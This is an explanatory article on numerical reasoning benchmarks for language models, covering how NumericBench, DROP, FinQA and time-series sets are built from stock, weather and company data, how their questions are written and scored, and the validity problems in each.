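# Benchmarks for numerical reasoning in language models: what they measure, how they are built from real-world data, and their validity problems

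## What a numerical reasoning benchmark is

A numerical reasoning benchmark is a set of questions that measures how well a language model works with the numbers in its input. A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that learns from a very large body of text how to continue the text it is given. In these benchmarks, the model is given numbers in some form, such as a plain list, an encyclopedia passage, a page of company accounts or months of daily weather readings, and then a question about them. To answer, it has to find a value, compare several, count, or calculate. Researchers run the same questions through many models and publish the share that each model gets right. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) released a typical example, NumericBench, which has 23,500 questions about number lists, stock prices, weather records, number sequences,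 simple sums and strings of mixed letters and digits.

### One list and three questions

A single test question, with everything a researcher needs to ask it and mark it, is an item. It has a context, a question, a reference answer (the answer that the benchmark's makers treat as correct) and a scoring rule. Suppose the context is this list of ten numbers:

12, 7.5, −3, 40, 9.9, 7.5, 18, 9.11, 26, 5

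| Kind of question | Question | Reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | Which number comes straight after the first 7.5? | −3 |
| Comparison | Which is the largest number below 10? | 9.9 |
| Aggregation | What is the average of the list? | 13.201 |

For the retrieval question, the model has to find the first 7.5 and copy the number next to it. If it uses the second 7.5 instead, it answers 18. For the comparison, it has to exclude 12, 40, 18 and 26 and rank the other six numbers, and it gets the answer wrong if it treats 9.11 as larger than 9.9. This is a well-known mistake among language models, and *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu et al., 2024) opens with it. The average depends on all ten values, which add up to 132.01. Misreading 40 as 41 would change the average but not the answers to the other two questions, −3 and 9.9. Questions like this one, whose answers depend on many values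 at once, are called aggregate questions.

The scoring rule determines which answers count as correct. Under exact match, only an answer identical to the reference earns credit, so 13.2 is marked wrong if the reference average is 13.201. If the rule rounds to two decimal places, 13.2 is correct. Li and colleagues score arithmetic to two decimal places, require the exact count when the model counts numbers in a string, and make all other tasks multiple choice with eight options. Their metric is accuracy, the percentage of items answered correctly.

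A model that picks at random among eight options gets 12.5% of items right on average. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 11.6% on 1,000 aggregate questions about number lists. Random guessing on 1,000 eight-option questions scores within about one percentage point of 12.5% two times out of three, so GPT-4o did no better than chance. The chance level is lower for open questions but not always zero, since guessing a small whole number for a count will sometimes be right.

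### Tokens and reasoning budget

A model receives text as tokens, which are often only part of a word or number. Software splits the text into tokens mostly by how often strings of characters occur, without regard to place value. Li and colleagues give the example of 10000, which becomes 100 and 00. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, blames this splitting when models judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. In this account, 9.11 often splits into 9, a point and 11, while 9.9 splits into 9, a point and 9, and 11 is larger than 9.

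That explanation is plausible for comparison, but it doesn't extend to every numerical failure. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight chat models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked only how many items each contained. Lists of random character strings took about four times as many tokens per item as lists of common English words, yet all seven models counted them more accurately. Ait Hou and colleagues acknowledge that random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the result doesn't rule out tokens as a cause.

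Length is also measured in tokens. The average number-list item in NumericBench is about 3,700 tokens long, and the average stock item is about 27,600.

A model's reasoning budget is how much intermediate text it may produce before answering, and it matters a great deal for numerical tasks. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered between 1 and 20 short records through long passages and had twelve groups of models count them. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, models that answered directly had a median accuracy of 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points depending on the group, averaged over all counts and over passages of up to 20,000 tokens. Shan and colleagues also examined the internal workings of two of the models. When answering directly, these models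 drew on all the records at once and formed only an approximate total, whereas when reasoning first, they retrieved the records one at a time and kept a running count.

Ni measured 293 tokens per request for Google's Gemini 3 at its lowest reasoning setting and 6,247 at its highest. The extra tokens improved results on unusually long numbers and slightly worsened them on ordinary ones. A score therefore means little without the token limit it was obtained under, which published results often omit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists published results in software engineering and mathematics, and many entries in its token limit column are blank.

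### Numeracy and mathematical problem solving

*Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018) defines numeracy as the ability to understand and work with numbers. In practice, that means reading 9.11 as a quantity a little over nine, judging which of two numbers is larger, and doing simple arithmetic. Numerical reasoning applies those skills to a context. Mathematical problem solving means working out what to calculate or how to prove something.

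Familiar tests mix problem solving with numeracy. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and Yang and colleagues analyze one of them. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May; how many does she sell in all? Working out that the answer is 48 plus half of 48 takes problem solving, while calculating 24 and then 72 takes numeracy. If the final answer is wrong, we can't tell which one failed. A right answer is weak evidence of numeracy, because people who write exam problems tend to pick whole numbers that come out neatly, unlike real data such as share prices. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to use a calculator because the models made so many calculation errors.

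Frontier models, the strongest available, now score above 95% on GSM8K, according to Ni, and language models can prove theorems. The reason to test them on counting and lookup as well is that they fail differently at these tasks. A reader or a proof-checking program can check a proof one step at a time, and most steps involve only a few quantities. Counting the days on which a share closed above its opening price takes no insight, but it may take hundreds of correct readings in a row, and a misreading can't be detected by looking at the total.

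Counting can also fail at unexpected list lengths. In the test by Ait Hou and colleagues, Qwen 2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, counted lists of ten items correctly every time but lists of eleven correctly only 5% of the time, and it tended to give a nearby even number for odd lengths. Yet when the seven models tested miscounted lists of common words, a simple statistical readout of their internal activity still recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of cases. The models had apparently encoded the count but failed to output it. Most of them date from 2024 and were told to return a single integer, so current models with a reasoning budget should do much better, but the example shows that general ability is a poor predictor of performance on a task this small.

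For a tidy spreadsheet, a model should write a short program and let the computer do the counting, and Ni recommends this approach for finance, engineering and medicine. Yang and colleagues exclude tools from their test because calling one for every number is slow and because they think a general intelligence ought to manage without them. The first reason is fair, but the second is closer to a matter of taste. Ni has a better defence of testing without tools, which is that a program calculates exactly but the model still has to pull the right quantities out of the text, keep the units straight and set up the right calculation. On that view, poor retrieval is a worry even in a model that has a calculator, while poor six-digit multiplication mostly isn't.

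### The six abilities in NumericBench

Li and colleagues divide numerical skill into six abilities and write separate questions for each.

| Ability | Example | Form of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number recognition | How many separate numbers are in the string effV2x98o7Lo? (Three: 2, 98 and 7) | Exact count |
| Arithmetic | What is 6.755 plus −1.225? (5.53) | Two decimal places |
| Contextual retrieval | When did a share's closing price first reach 61.76 yuan? | One of eight options |
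| Comparison | Of the days with cloud cover under 9%, which had the highest air pressure? | One of eight options |
| Summary | On how many days between two dates did a share close above its opening price? | One of eight options |
| Logical reasoning | What comes next in a sequence such as 2, 6, 18, 54? (162) | One of eight options |

Some of the category names can mislead. "Summary" refers to aggregate questions, not written summaries, and "logical reasoning" covers only the continuation of number sequences. Number recognition and arithmetic test numeracy in the ordinary sense, with hardly any context to search, while retrieval, comparison and summary each come in three versions, for number lists, stock records and weather records. The categories also overlap. The air-pressure question in the table is a comparison, but a model must first retrieve every day that meets the cloud condition.

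Li and colleagues also had three undergraduates take the test. The students scored 100% on retrieval, comparison, summary and counting numbers in strings, but only 52.6% on number sequences. Either the sequences are hard for people too or some of them have more than one defensible continuation, so a low model score on them is weaker evidence of poor numerical reasoning than a low score on retrieval.

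### From DROP to the time-series sets

The history starts with reading comprehension. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) had crowd workers write 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages, many of them on American football games, and accepted only questions that a reading system of the day got wrong. On a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, the best existing system scored 32.7%, a model built for the benchmark 47.0%, and human experts 96.4%. *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) moved to company earnings reports. Eleven finance professionals wrote its 8,281 questions, and the best system got 65% against 91% for experts. GSM8K, with 8,500 word problems of two to eight steps each, came out the same year. Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example solutions) would need a model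 of 10<sup>16</sup> parameters to solve 80% of it, about 57,000 times the size of the largest model they used. Five years later frontier models score above 95%, which suggests that extrapolating from such scores can be unreliable.

From late 2024 on, researchers returned to testing basic numerical skills. Number Cookbook draws 17 tasks from the school curriculum, such as adding, comparing or finding a given digit, and applies them to whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation, which gives 41 meaningful combinations of task and number format. NumericBench, from early 2025, uses lists and daily records. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests counting and aggregation over very long texts, including transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games.

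Some benchmarks test reasoning about time series, which are measurements in order of time. *MTBENCH* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) pairs share prices with financial news and weather readings with storm reports. TimeSeriesExam generates multiple-choice questions from 104 expert-written templates, which are questions with blanks that a program fills in (*Perceive, Solve, Reason*, 2026). Time-MQA is far larger, with over 200,000 question-answer pairs from 12 fields (*TimeART*, 2026). The 2026 sets are smaller and sort their questions more carefully. *MMTS-BENCH* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 2,424 pairs, and *TSRBench* has 4,125 problems from 14 fields. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) separates benchmarks for understanding a series from benchmarks for forecasting it. One sample question in MTBench asks for a forecast of tomorrow's lowest temperature. The input doesn't determine the answer,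 so a model can read every value correctly and still be wrong. A benchmark that mixes such questions with lookup and counting produces an average that is hard to interpret.

Each of these papers reports on the models of its own year. In early 2025, Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the Llama 3 series. They left out OpenAI's o1, one of the first models to produce long reasoning before answering, because of the cost. GPT-4o scored between 11.6% and 41.7% on number lists, depending on the ability tested. When Ni ran parts of NumericBench again in 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% on lists of 100 numbers. The two tests may not match item for item, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 33.9% on the same lists as GPT-5.4. That gap is so wide that the testing procedure is as likely a cause as the models. Still, a 2025 score clearly understates what the best models can now do. Even GPT-5.4 is no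 longer near the frontier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as the frontier models of July 2026, and the companies behind them have released stronger models since.

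## Turning stock, weather and company data into text

Benchmark builders first collect or generate numbers, then write them out as text that a model can read, a step called serialisation. Li and colleagues collected two kinds of real data for NumericBench. The stock records come from Eastmoney, a Chinese financial website, and give eighteen attributes for each trading day, including the opening and closing price, the trading volume and the price-earnings ratio (the share price divided by the company's annual profit per share). The weather records come from Open-Meteo, a free service that programs can query for temperature, rainfall, humidity, wind and similar values at a given latitude and longitude. NumericBench also includes synthetic lists that mix whole numbers with decimals. These lists have no dates, units or attribute names, so they act as a rough control for the stock and weather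 data.

### One day as the model reads it

Here is one day from the stock set and one from the weather set, shortened to a few attributes each:

```
{date: 2024-06-19, close_price: 9.79, open_price: 9.4, ...}
{date: 2024-07-21, pressure_msl: 999.96, ..., cloud_cover: 61.5}
```

The weather record gives the air pressure at sea level and the percentage of cloud cover. Its other attributes include the dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense) two metres above the ground. A full item contains hundreds of these records. In Li and colleagues' sample prompts for number lists, the question and its eight options come first and the data last.

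Half of each set in NumericBench is short and half is long, so the average lengths of about 3,700 tokens for lists and 27,000 for stock and weather data don't match any actual item. The lists have about 800 or 6,600 tokens, and the stock and weather items about 18,500 or 36,500. File names in the public copy of the data, TreeAILab's *NumericBench*, show that the stock items cover 150 or 300 trading days and the weather items 200 or 400 days. A day of stock data therefore takes about 122 tokens and a day of weather about 91, compared with 7 or 8 for one number in a list.

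Labels account for a good part of the record's length, because it repeats "close_price", "open_price" and the other attribute names for every day. A comma-separated table would name each attribute once, at the top, and save thousands of tokens, but the model would have to count commas to work out which of eighteen columns a value belongs to. NumericBench's layout puts each value next to its name.

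FinQA's contexts are far shorter, averaging 688 tokens, and each is a single page from a company's earnings report. Chen and colleagues started from reports that S&P 500 companies published between 1999 and 2019, and kept only pages with at most one table. They also dropped tables with more than 20 rows, more than two headers or nested layouts. That left 12,719 real pages with fairly simple tables, of which 2,789 ended up in the dataset. The average table in the dataset has six rows. About 62% of the questions need only the table, 23% only the text and 14% both. The question-answering system that Chen and colleagues built for FinQA turns each table row into a sentence, such as "the risk-free interest rate of 2006 is 5%". This keeps name, year and value together, much as NumericBench's records do.

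MTBench pairs the numbers with a text from a different source, either a news story or a storm report, and the model has to relate the two.

*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write questions about any dataset a user supplies. It produced 209 questions from daily closing prices on Yahoo Finance and 95 from WeatherBench 2, a collection for testing weather forecasts.

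| Benchmark | Source of the numbers | What the model gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NumericBench, lists | Generated | 100 or 1,000 bare numbers |
| NumericBench, stocks | Eastmoney | 150 or 300 trading days with eighteen attributes each |
| NumericBench, weather | Open-Meteo | 200 or 400 days with several attributes each |
| MTBench | Share prices and temperature records | A series with a news story or storm report |
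| FinQA | S&P 500 earnings reports | One page of text with a small table |
| TimeSeriesExamAgent, finance | Yahoo Finance | Up to 3,000 daily closing prices, usually as a chart |

### Text, chart or encoder

Gwiazda and colleagues mostly showed models a chart of the series instead of the numbers. To test whether this mattered, they asked four models 197 questions about heart recordings, giving the data once as a chart and once as comma-separated numbers with three decimals. All four did worse with the numbers, by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. Three of the gaps are under 3 points, which could easily be chance with so few questions, and heart recordings are well suited to charts because doctors read them as curves. Chart resolution mattered more for GPT-4o, whose score rose from 31.0% to 41.6% when the resolution went from 25 to 50 dots per inch.

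Charts show exact values poorly, though. A chart ten inches wide at 50 dots per inch has 500 columns of pixels, so each column would have to cover four days of a 2,000-day price series. No model could tell from such a chart which day a price first reached 61.76 yuan.

Trirat, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Collaborative Debate for Zero-Shot Time Series Reasoning*, argue that writing all the data out as text overflows the model's context window and makes its arithmetic unreliable. In their method, one copy of a model reads the accompanying text, another looks at charts and a third looks up values with a tool. Further copies then check the resulting claims by running code. They report an improvement of 7.39% over competing methods on MTBench. Simply giving a model both a chart and the numbers seems to help little, since *TSRBench* found that current models fail to benefit from combining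 the two.

A third route skips both forms and feeds the series through a separate encoder, a network that turns stretches of the series directly into the model's internal representation. *PATRA* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this to make trends and seasonal patterns easier to pick out. Before encoding, PATRA normalises each series, which in the standard procedure means subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. A share that climbs from 10 to 12 yuan then looks the same as one that climbs from 100 to 120. That is fine for questions about the trend, but it removes the original values needed for lookup questions, unless the model receives the mean and spread some other way.

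### Closed days, share splits and units

NumericBench's questions refer to the records in the prompt, so an error in the source usually does no harm. If Eastmoney had recorded 9.97 for a share that closed at 9.79, the right answer would still be the one based on 9.97. Defects matter when they make a question ambiguous, or when the numbers contradict each other or accompanying text.

Stock exchanges close at weekends and on holidays, so it isn't obvious whether rises on Friday and Monday count as consecutive. Three of NumericBench's stock questions settle this by specifying "Excluding non-trading days". Suspended shares are harder to handle, because one data provider may leave out the days of the suspension while another repeats the last price with a volume of zero. The repeated price would interrupt a run of rises, and the zero would make the answer undefined for a question that divides by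 volume, as one of NumericBench's does.

Share splits change the numbers more drastically. In a two-for-one split, each share becomes two and the price halves, so shareholders lose nothing. Providers therefore offer adjusted prices, which scale down all prices from before the split. Suppose a share closes at 18, 19 and 20 yuan, splits two for one, and then closes at 10.2 and 10.5. The unadjusted price first reaches 19 yuan on the second day, and the series has two rises, a fall and another rise. The adjusted series is 9, 9.5, 10, 10.2 and 10.5, so it never reaches 19 and rises four times in a row. Either series gives a definite answer, but a reader needs to know which one was used. Eastmoney offers unadjusted prices and two adjusted versions, and Li and colleagues don't state which they used.

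Dividends cause the same problem more gradually. Yahoo Finance lists one closing price adjusted only for splits and another also adjusted for dividends. In their instructions to the question-writing model, Gwiazda and colleagues mention only a daily closing price. One resulting question covers 2,000 trading days, or about eight years. If a share pays 3.5% a year in dividends, its fully adjusted price at the start of such a period is about a quarter below the price buyers paid. Each new dividend also changes all earlier adjusted prices, so someone who downloads the same history a year later gets different numbers.

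Price adjustment causes the most trouble when a benchmark pairs numbers with text, as MTBench does. Nvidia's shares passed $1,000 in May 2024, and the company split them ten for one the following month. News stories from that May give prices above $1,000, while a split-adjusted history shows roughly $100 for the same days. A model can't resolve this conflict from the prompt. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) reports fidelity problems and information leakage in existing forecasting benchmarks that pair series with text. Its replacement, TimesX, uses software agents to refresh the data automatically.

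Units can cause errors even when every value is correct. NumericBench gives trading volume in lots, usually 100 shares each, and trading value in thousands of yuan. One question asks for the day with the highest average price, defined as value divided by volume. If a million shares change hands at 9.79 yuan, the record shows a value of 9,790 and a volume of 10,000, which gives an average price of 0.979, a tenth of the real price. If the question asked for the price, both 0.979 and 9.79 would be defensible answers, but it asks only for the day, and a constant factor of ten doesn't change the ranking.

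FinQA's showcase example, a page from a Garmin report, is a similar case. In the text, the total fair value of the shares that vested in 2006 is "$9,413", and in the table, the average value per option is $20.01. Dividing the first by the second gives 470 shares. But the outstanding options in the same passage are worth $204.1 million, so the $9,413 is evidently in thousands and the true figure is about 470,000 shares. A model would have followed the calculation correctly whether or not it corrected for the unit.

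Rounding can create ties. If temperatures of 31.24 and 31.18 degrees both become 31.2, a question about the hottest day has two right answers. Excess precision uses extra tokens. NumericBench's lists include values such as −2568.1542995196, and almost none of those decimals matter when the question is which number is largest.

### Modelled weather and later revisions

Open-Meteo's historical values come largely from reanalyses, not directly from weather stations. A reanalysis runs a weather model over past years, repeatedly correcting it with observations, and produces an estimate for every cell of a grid, with cells roughly 9 to 25 kilometres across. WeatherBench 2 also takes its reference weather mainly from a reanalysis. The advantage for a benchmark is that the series has no gaps. It doesn't matter that the values are estimates when counting days above a threshold, but it might when they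 appear beside a storm report, because a cell average smooths out a cloudburst that flooded one town.

Each day of weather also has to be reduced to one number per attribute. NumericBench includes questions about when the temperature first reached a given value. If the record holds the daily mean, a day that was 33 degrees in the afternoon and 23 at night counts as about 28, so according to the record it did not reach 30. The question still has a definite answer if a model takes the record literally, but a model that considers what daily temperatures normally mean could reject that answer.

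Source data can also change after publication. Reanalysis centres publish preliminary values for recent days and replace them with final ones some months later, and companies restate earlier years' figures in later reports. NumericBench and FinQA avoid most of this problem by distributing a fixed copy of the data, but the copy itself can be revised. TreeAILab updated NumericBench's weather retrieval questions about a month after first uploading the benchmark, and its short description of the change did not say what was wrong.

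The original weather retrieval scores looked oddly low. DeepSeek-V3 got 47.5% on stock retrieval but only 10.9% on weather retrieval, which is below chance, and GPT-4o fell from 37.5% to 15.4%, although the two tasks have similar questions and items of about the same length. A fault in the original set would explain this, but the three students who took the test scored 100% on it, which is evidence against a widespread fault. Reports of scores on these questions should state which version of the files was used.

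### Adding attributes that no question uses

Li and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant data hurts accuracy by adding two, four or six extra attributes to every stock and weather record and asking questions that didn't involve them. Most models became less accurate as the number of extra attributes rose. Qwen2.5-72B couldn't process the longest versions because they exceeded the input limit of the service that ran it.

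Li and colleagues conclude that irrelevant context impairs retrieval and reasoning, but their experiment can't separate this effect from that of longer input. At about seven tokens per attribute, six more attributes make a stock record a third longer, and a 300-day item grows from roughly 36,600 tokens to 49,000. Longer contexts lower accuracy in NumericBench anyway. A cleaner design would add the same number of tokens in two ways, once as extra attributes and once as extra days outside the period the question covers, and compare the results.

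No stock question uses more than three attributes besides the date, so about fifteen of the original eighteen were already irrelevant to any given question, and the test raised that number to about twenty-one. A version that began with only the necessary columns would probably show a larger effect. It would also be closer to what a careful user does, which is to delete irrelevant columns before asking. Low starting scores also hide part of any effect. A model that gets 15% on weather retrieval with eight options has almost no room to fall, because random guessing would get 12.5%.

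### Real or synthetic numbers

Once the records are fixed and a NumericBench question is clear about closed days and units, a program can count the days above a threshold as reliably in real prices as in invented ones. Certainty about the answer, the usual argument for synthetic data, is therefore hardly an advantage for these questions.

Certainty about the correct answer matters more for properties that nobody can simply compute from the series. Gwiazda and colleagues include a synthetic test, TimeSeriesExam, with questions such as whether a series is stationary, meaning that its average and variability stay the same over time. The makers choose the answer first, then use a generator written for that answer option to produce a series for which it is true. This makes the answer certain for the process that generated the series, but not for the particular series. Each series has only 128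 steps, and over that length a random walk (a series that moves up or down at random from its last value) can look just like a steady trend. A model could therefore describe the numbers well and still be marked wrong.

Real data have structure that random numbers lack. A day's high is never below its close, and a share price usually moves a percent or two from one day to the next. A model that reads the adjacent row of a price series by mistake therefore reports a nearly correct value, while in a random list it may report one with a different size and sign. Real series also contain the suspensions, splits and repeated values that cause software errors in practice, unless the benchmark's makers filter them out, as Chen and colleagues filtered out complicated tables.

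NumericBench can't show how much that structure matters, because its lists are much shorter than its real records, have no labels, and come with different questions. GPT-4o did better on lists than on weather data on retrieval questions (41.7% against 15.4%) but much worse on comparison questions (30.6% against 64.2%), so it isn't clear which kind of data is harder. Yin and colleagues use both real and synthetic series in MMTS-Bench, but that alone doesn't isolate the effect either. A proper control would keep the dates, the eighteen attributes and the questions, and replace only the values with invented ones in the same range. This would also prevent a model from benefiting from remembering the real prices.

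## Writing the questions

Benchmark makers fill in question templates with a program, pay people to write questions about the data, or have a language model write the templates. The method affects how much of the data a question tests and how often a question has more than one defensible answer.

### Filling in templates

For NumericBench's list, stock and weather datasets, Li and colleagues wrote nine sets of question templates, one for each pairing of a dataset with an ability (retrieval, comparison or summary). They print 66 templates and indicate that the summary sets contain a few more. For each list or series, they picked a template at random from the matching set, filled in its blanks by fixed rules and labelled the answer. This produced 9,000 of the benchmark's 23,500 questions.

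| Blank | Rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number to find in a list | Any number from that list | −3095 |
| Threshold for a stock or weather attribute | Between the attribute's lowest and highest value | Cloud cover below 9% |
| Size of a "top" group | 30% of the series | The 45 days with the highest trading value, out of 150 |
| Start and end of a date range | The days 20% and 80% of the way through the series | 31 July to 13 December 2024 |
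| Start and end of a stretch of a list | 20% and 80% of the list's length | Indices 20 and 80 |

A date range therefore always covers the middle 60% of the series, and the one in the table contains about 90 trading days, as expected for a 150-day series. Because each threshold lies inside its attribute's range, at least one day normally meets any single condition.

The threshold rule has some awkward side effects, though. Suppose a share closes at 50 yuan on the first day of a series and its closing price ranges from 40 to 60 over the whole period. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, half of all thresholds are below 50. The share is then already above the threshold on the first day, so the first day is the answer to "when did the close first reach x?". In general, the chance of this is

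(first price − lowest price) / (highest price − lowest price).

For these items, a model needs to read only one record out of 150 or 300. Li and colleagues don't say whether they draw thresholds evenly, but any rule that spreads them across the range has the same problem to some degree.

Skewed attributes cause the opposite problem. Suppose the wettest day in a weather series had 80 mm of rain and only five days had more than 20 mm. A threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 80 mm is above 20 mm three times out of four. When it is, the answer to "how many days had more than x mm?" is at most five, and the average wind speed on those days is based on at most five values. NumericBench classes both as summary questions, but in practice they test whether a model can spot a few outliers. Setting thresholds by rank, for example at the rainfall that a fifth of days exceed, would avoid this.

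A fault in a template also affects every question built from it. The 1,000 stock retrieval questions come from only six templates, so one badly worded template would affect about 170 questions, or 17% of the stock retrieval score.

The weather retrieval set shows how much a small change to the templates can matter. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues asked for the first date on which the temperature, humidity or another attribute passed a threshold. In the July 2025 conference version, they asked for the last date. GPT-4o's score on this set roughly tripled, to 48.8%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose to 27.6%, while their scores on the other sets stayed the same. Neither version explains the change. The original scores already suggested that some items were faulty, and the change may have come with a repair to them. Position could also play a part, because the data come at the end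 of the prompt, so the last day above a threshold tends to be close to where the model starts its answer.

### Questions written by people

For DROP, Dua and colleagues collected about 7,000 Wikipedia passages that tell a sequence of events with many figures, or that contain at least twenty numbers. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker received five random passages and earned $5 for writing at least twelve questions, with answers, about any of them. The instructions included examples of subtraction, counting, finding a maximum and similar operations.

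The workers had to write questions that BiDAF, a reading system from 2017, could not answer correctly, and it ran while they wrote. An answer could be a stretch of text, a date or a number, but a number was allowed only if the question named a unit, as in "How many yards did Brady run?". Naming the unit prevents a common ambiguity. In one example, a painting estimated at $12 million sells for $16.3 million, and the question is how many dollars above the estimate it sold for. Because the unit is dollars, the answer is 4300000 rather than 4.3.

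BiDAF answers by copying words from the passage, so the easiest way for workers to beat it was to ask for something the passage doesn't contain, such as a difference or a total. This is probably one reason why 66% of the answers in DROP's training set are numbers. But BiDAF also counts as failing when the worker's own answer is wrong or the question is unclear, so this filter lets bad questions through as easily as hard ones. Dua and colleagues partly made up for this by collecting at least two more answers to every question in the development and test sets and removing the 0.7% of questions that workers marked as invalid. They didn't do this for the training questions, which are about 80% of the total.

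Some unclear questions remain even among the paper's examples. In one passage, James Douglas marries "before 1543" and succeeds to his father-in-law's title in 1553. The question is how many years after the marriage he succeeded, and the reference answer is 10. But 10 is only the minimum, since the passage doesn't give the year of the wedding.

Chen and colleagues decided that crowd workers couldn't write good questions about company accounts, so they hired eleven finance professionals through the freelancing site UpWork to write FinQA's questions. Each candidate first wrote sample questions for four report pages. Once hired, an expert could write up to two questions about a page or skip it. The work took about eight weeks and paid about $2 a question, or $35 an hour on average.

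Each question came with two further pieces of work. The expert wrote out the calculation as a program of at most five steps, and marked the sentences and table rows that it used. The program could use ten operations: add, subtract, multiply, divide, compare two numbers, raise to a power, and take the maximum, minimum, sum or average of a table row. The Garmin page from the previous section has a question about how the number of vested shares changed from 2005 to 2006. Its calculation, in this notation, is:

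```
divide(9413, 20.01), divide(8249, 9.48), subtract(#0, #1)
```

Here #0 and #1 stand for the results of the first two steps, 470.4 and 870.1, so the answer is −399.7.

The program is useful because it records how the expert understood the question. A finance reader might object that $20.01 is the average value of options granted in 2006, while the shares that vested that year mostly date from earlier grants with other values. If the answer key gave only "−399.7", the source of the disagreement would be hard to find.

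The fixed set of operations also limited what the experts could ask. It has no counting operation, so they couldn't ask a question like "in how many years did revenue exceed $5 billion?", which is the standard kind of summary question in NumericBench. Most FinQA questions are short ratio calculations. Single-step programs make up 59% of the total, only 8% have three or more steps, and 45% of all operations are divisions.

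### Templates written by a language model

Experts are expensive, and a fixed set of templates covers only the datasets its makers had in mind. Gwiazda and colleagues therefore have language models write the templates. Besides the dataset, the user supplies a short description of the exam, and the pipeline then works as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists concepts from the field that could make good questions. It can also draw on a web search or a document from the user.
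2. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, receives the description, a summary of the data, one of the concepts and three example templates. It writes a new template as a Python function, which contains the question and its options, picks a series from the dataset and calculates which option is right.
3. A structure check runs the function to produce three questions and rejects it if it crashes or returns the wrong format.
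4. GPT-4o judges whether the question fits the subject, whether answering it requires the series, and whether it is free of ambiguity.
5. GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o mini answer the same three questions from the template. If the weaker model does better, the pipeline rejects the template.

Claude can revise a rejected template up to three times, using the error message or the judge's objections. An accepted template costs about nine cents, and the pipeline takes four or five questions from each.

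On the first attempt, 71.5% of templates passed. Another 9.9% crashed, 17.8% failed because the weaker model did better, and the judge rejected 0.8%.

Three questions per model are far too few for the last filter to identify bad templates reliably. The idea behind it is sensible, since a question that good models miss and poor models get right may well have a wrong answer key. But suppose GPT-4o gets 60% of a template's questions right and GPT-4o mini gets 40%, independently of each other. The weaker model will still do better on three questions about 18% of the time. This is almost exactly the rejection rate that Gwiazda and colleagues report, so chance alone could account for all of those rejections. The filter also misses most bad templates. If a template's answers are so arbitrary that both models are in effect guessing among four options, the weaker one does better only 31% of the time,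 so 69% of such templates pass. With thirty questions per model, the chance of wrongly rejecting the first template would fall from 18% to about 4%.

For TimeSeriesExam, their test with templates written by people, Gwiazda and colleagues used a more thorough method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question (how sharply the question separates strong from weak models). The probability of a correct answer is then

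P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>).

In each of up to three rounds, they replaced questions that had a low combined score for difficulty and discrimination. This method uses far more answers than the three-question filter. It also removes easy questions on purpose, so a low score on the final test partly reflects how the questions were selected.

The model judge seems to be the weakest check. In the sample template that Gwiazda and colleagues print, the question is whether a share's price trend shows strong momentum or signs of weakness and a possible reversal. The function decides this with a score and cutoffs that are not given in the question. The score is the sum of 0.4 times the fraction of days on which the price moved in its more common direction, up to 0.3 for long runs of rises or falls, and up to 0.3 for the total gain or loss. "Strong" requires a score of at least 0.7 and a run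 of at least five days in one direction. Otherwise the answer is "weakness" if the score is below 0.4 or if fewer than 60% of days went in the more common direction.

Suppose a share gains 40% over 200 days, rising on 55% of them, with runs that last two days on average. Its score is 0.22 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.64, too low for "strong". Since 55% is below 60%, the reference answer is that the trend shows weakness and frequent reversals, though most people looking at the chart would see a strong upward trend. This template uses periods of 50 to 200 days, over which few shares rise or fall on 60% of days, so "weakness" will be the reference answer for most series. A judge that looks mainly at the wording would probably miss this, because the wording is fine on its own but doesn't match the code.

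Human reviewers can also catch unnatural wording. Cardiologists who looked at the heart-recording questions objected to "peak-to-peak QRS", a phrase specialists don't use (QRS is the tall spike in each heartbeat). Gwiazda and colleagues added an instruction to use wording natural to specialists, and a second consultation confirmed that this solved the problem.

### Questions with several right answers

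Hidden cut-offs are an extreme case. Ordinary words can also leave a question with two or more right answers, even when every number in the data is correct. Take five closing prices:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close (yuan) | 9.40 | 9.79 | 9.55 | 9.82 | 9.75 |

The answer to "On which date did the close first reach 9.75?" is day 2 if "reach" means at or above 9.75, and day 5 if it means equal to 9.75. In their stock prompt, Li and colleagues define "reaching" a number as being greater than or equal to it, and "exceeding" as being greater than it. Under this rule, the answer is day 2.

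The rule doesn't always match ordinary usage. If a share closes at 60, 55, 49 and 45 yuan on four successive days, most people would say that it reached 50 on the third day, on the way down. Under the rule, it reached 50 on the first day, because 60 is more than 50.

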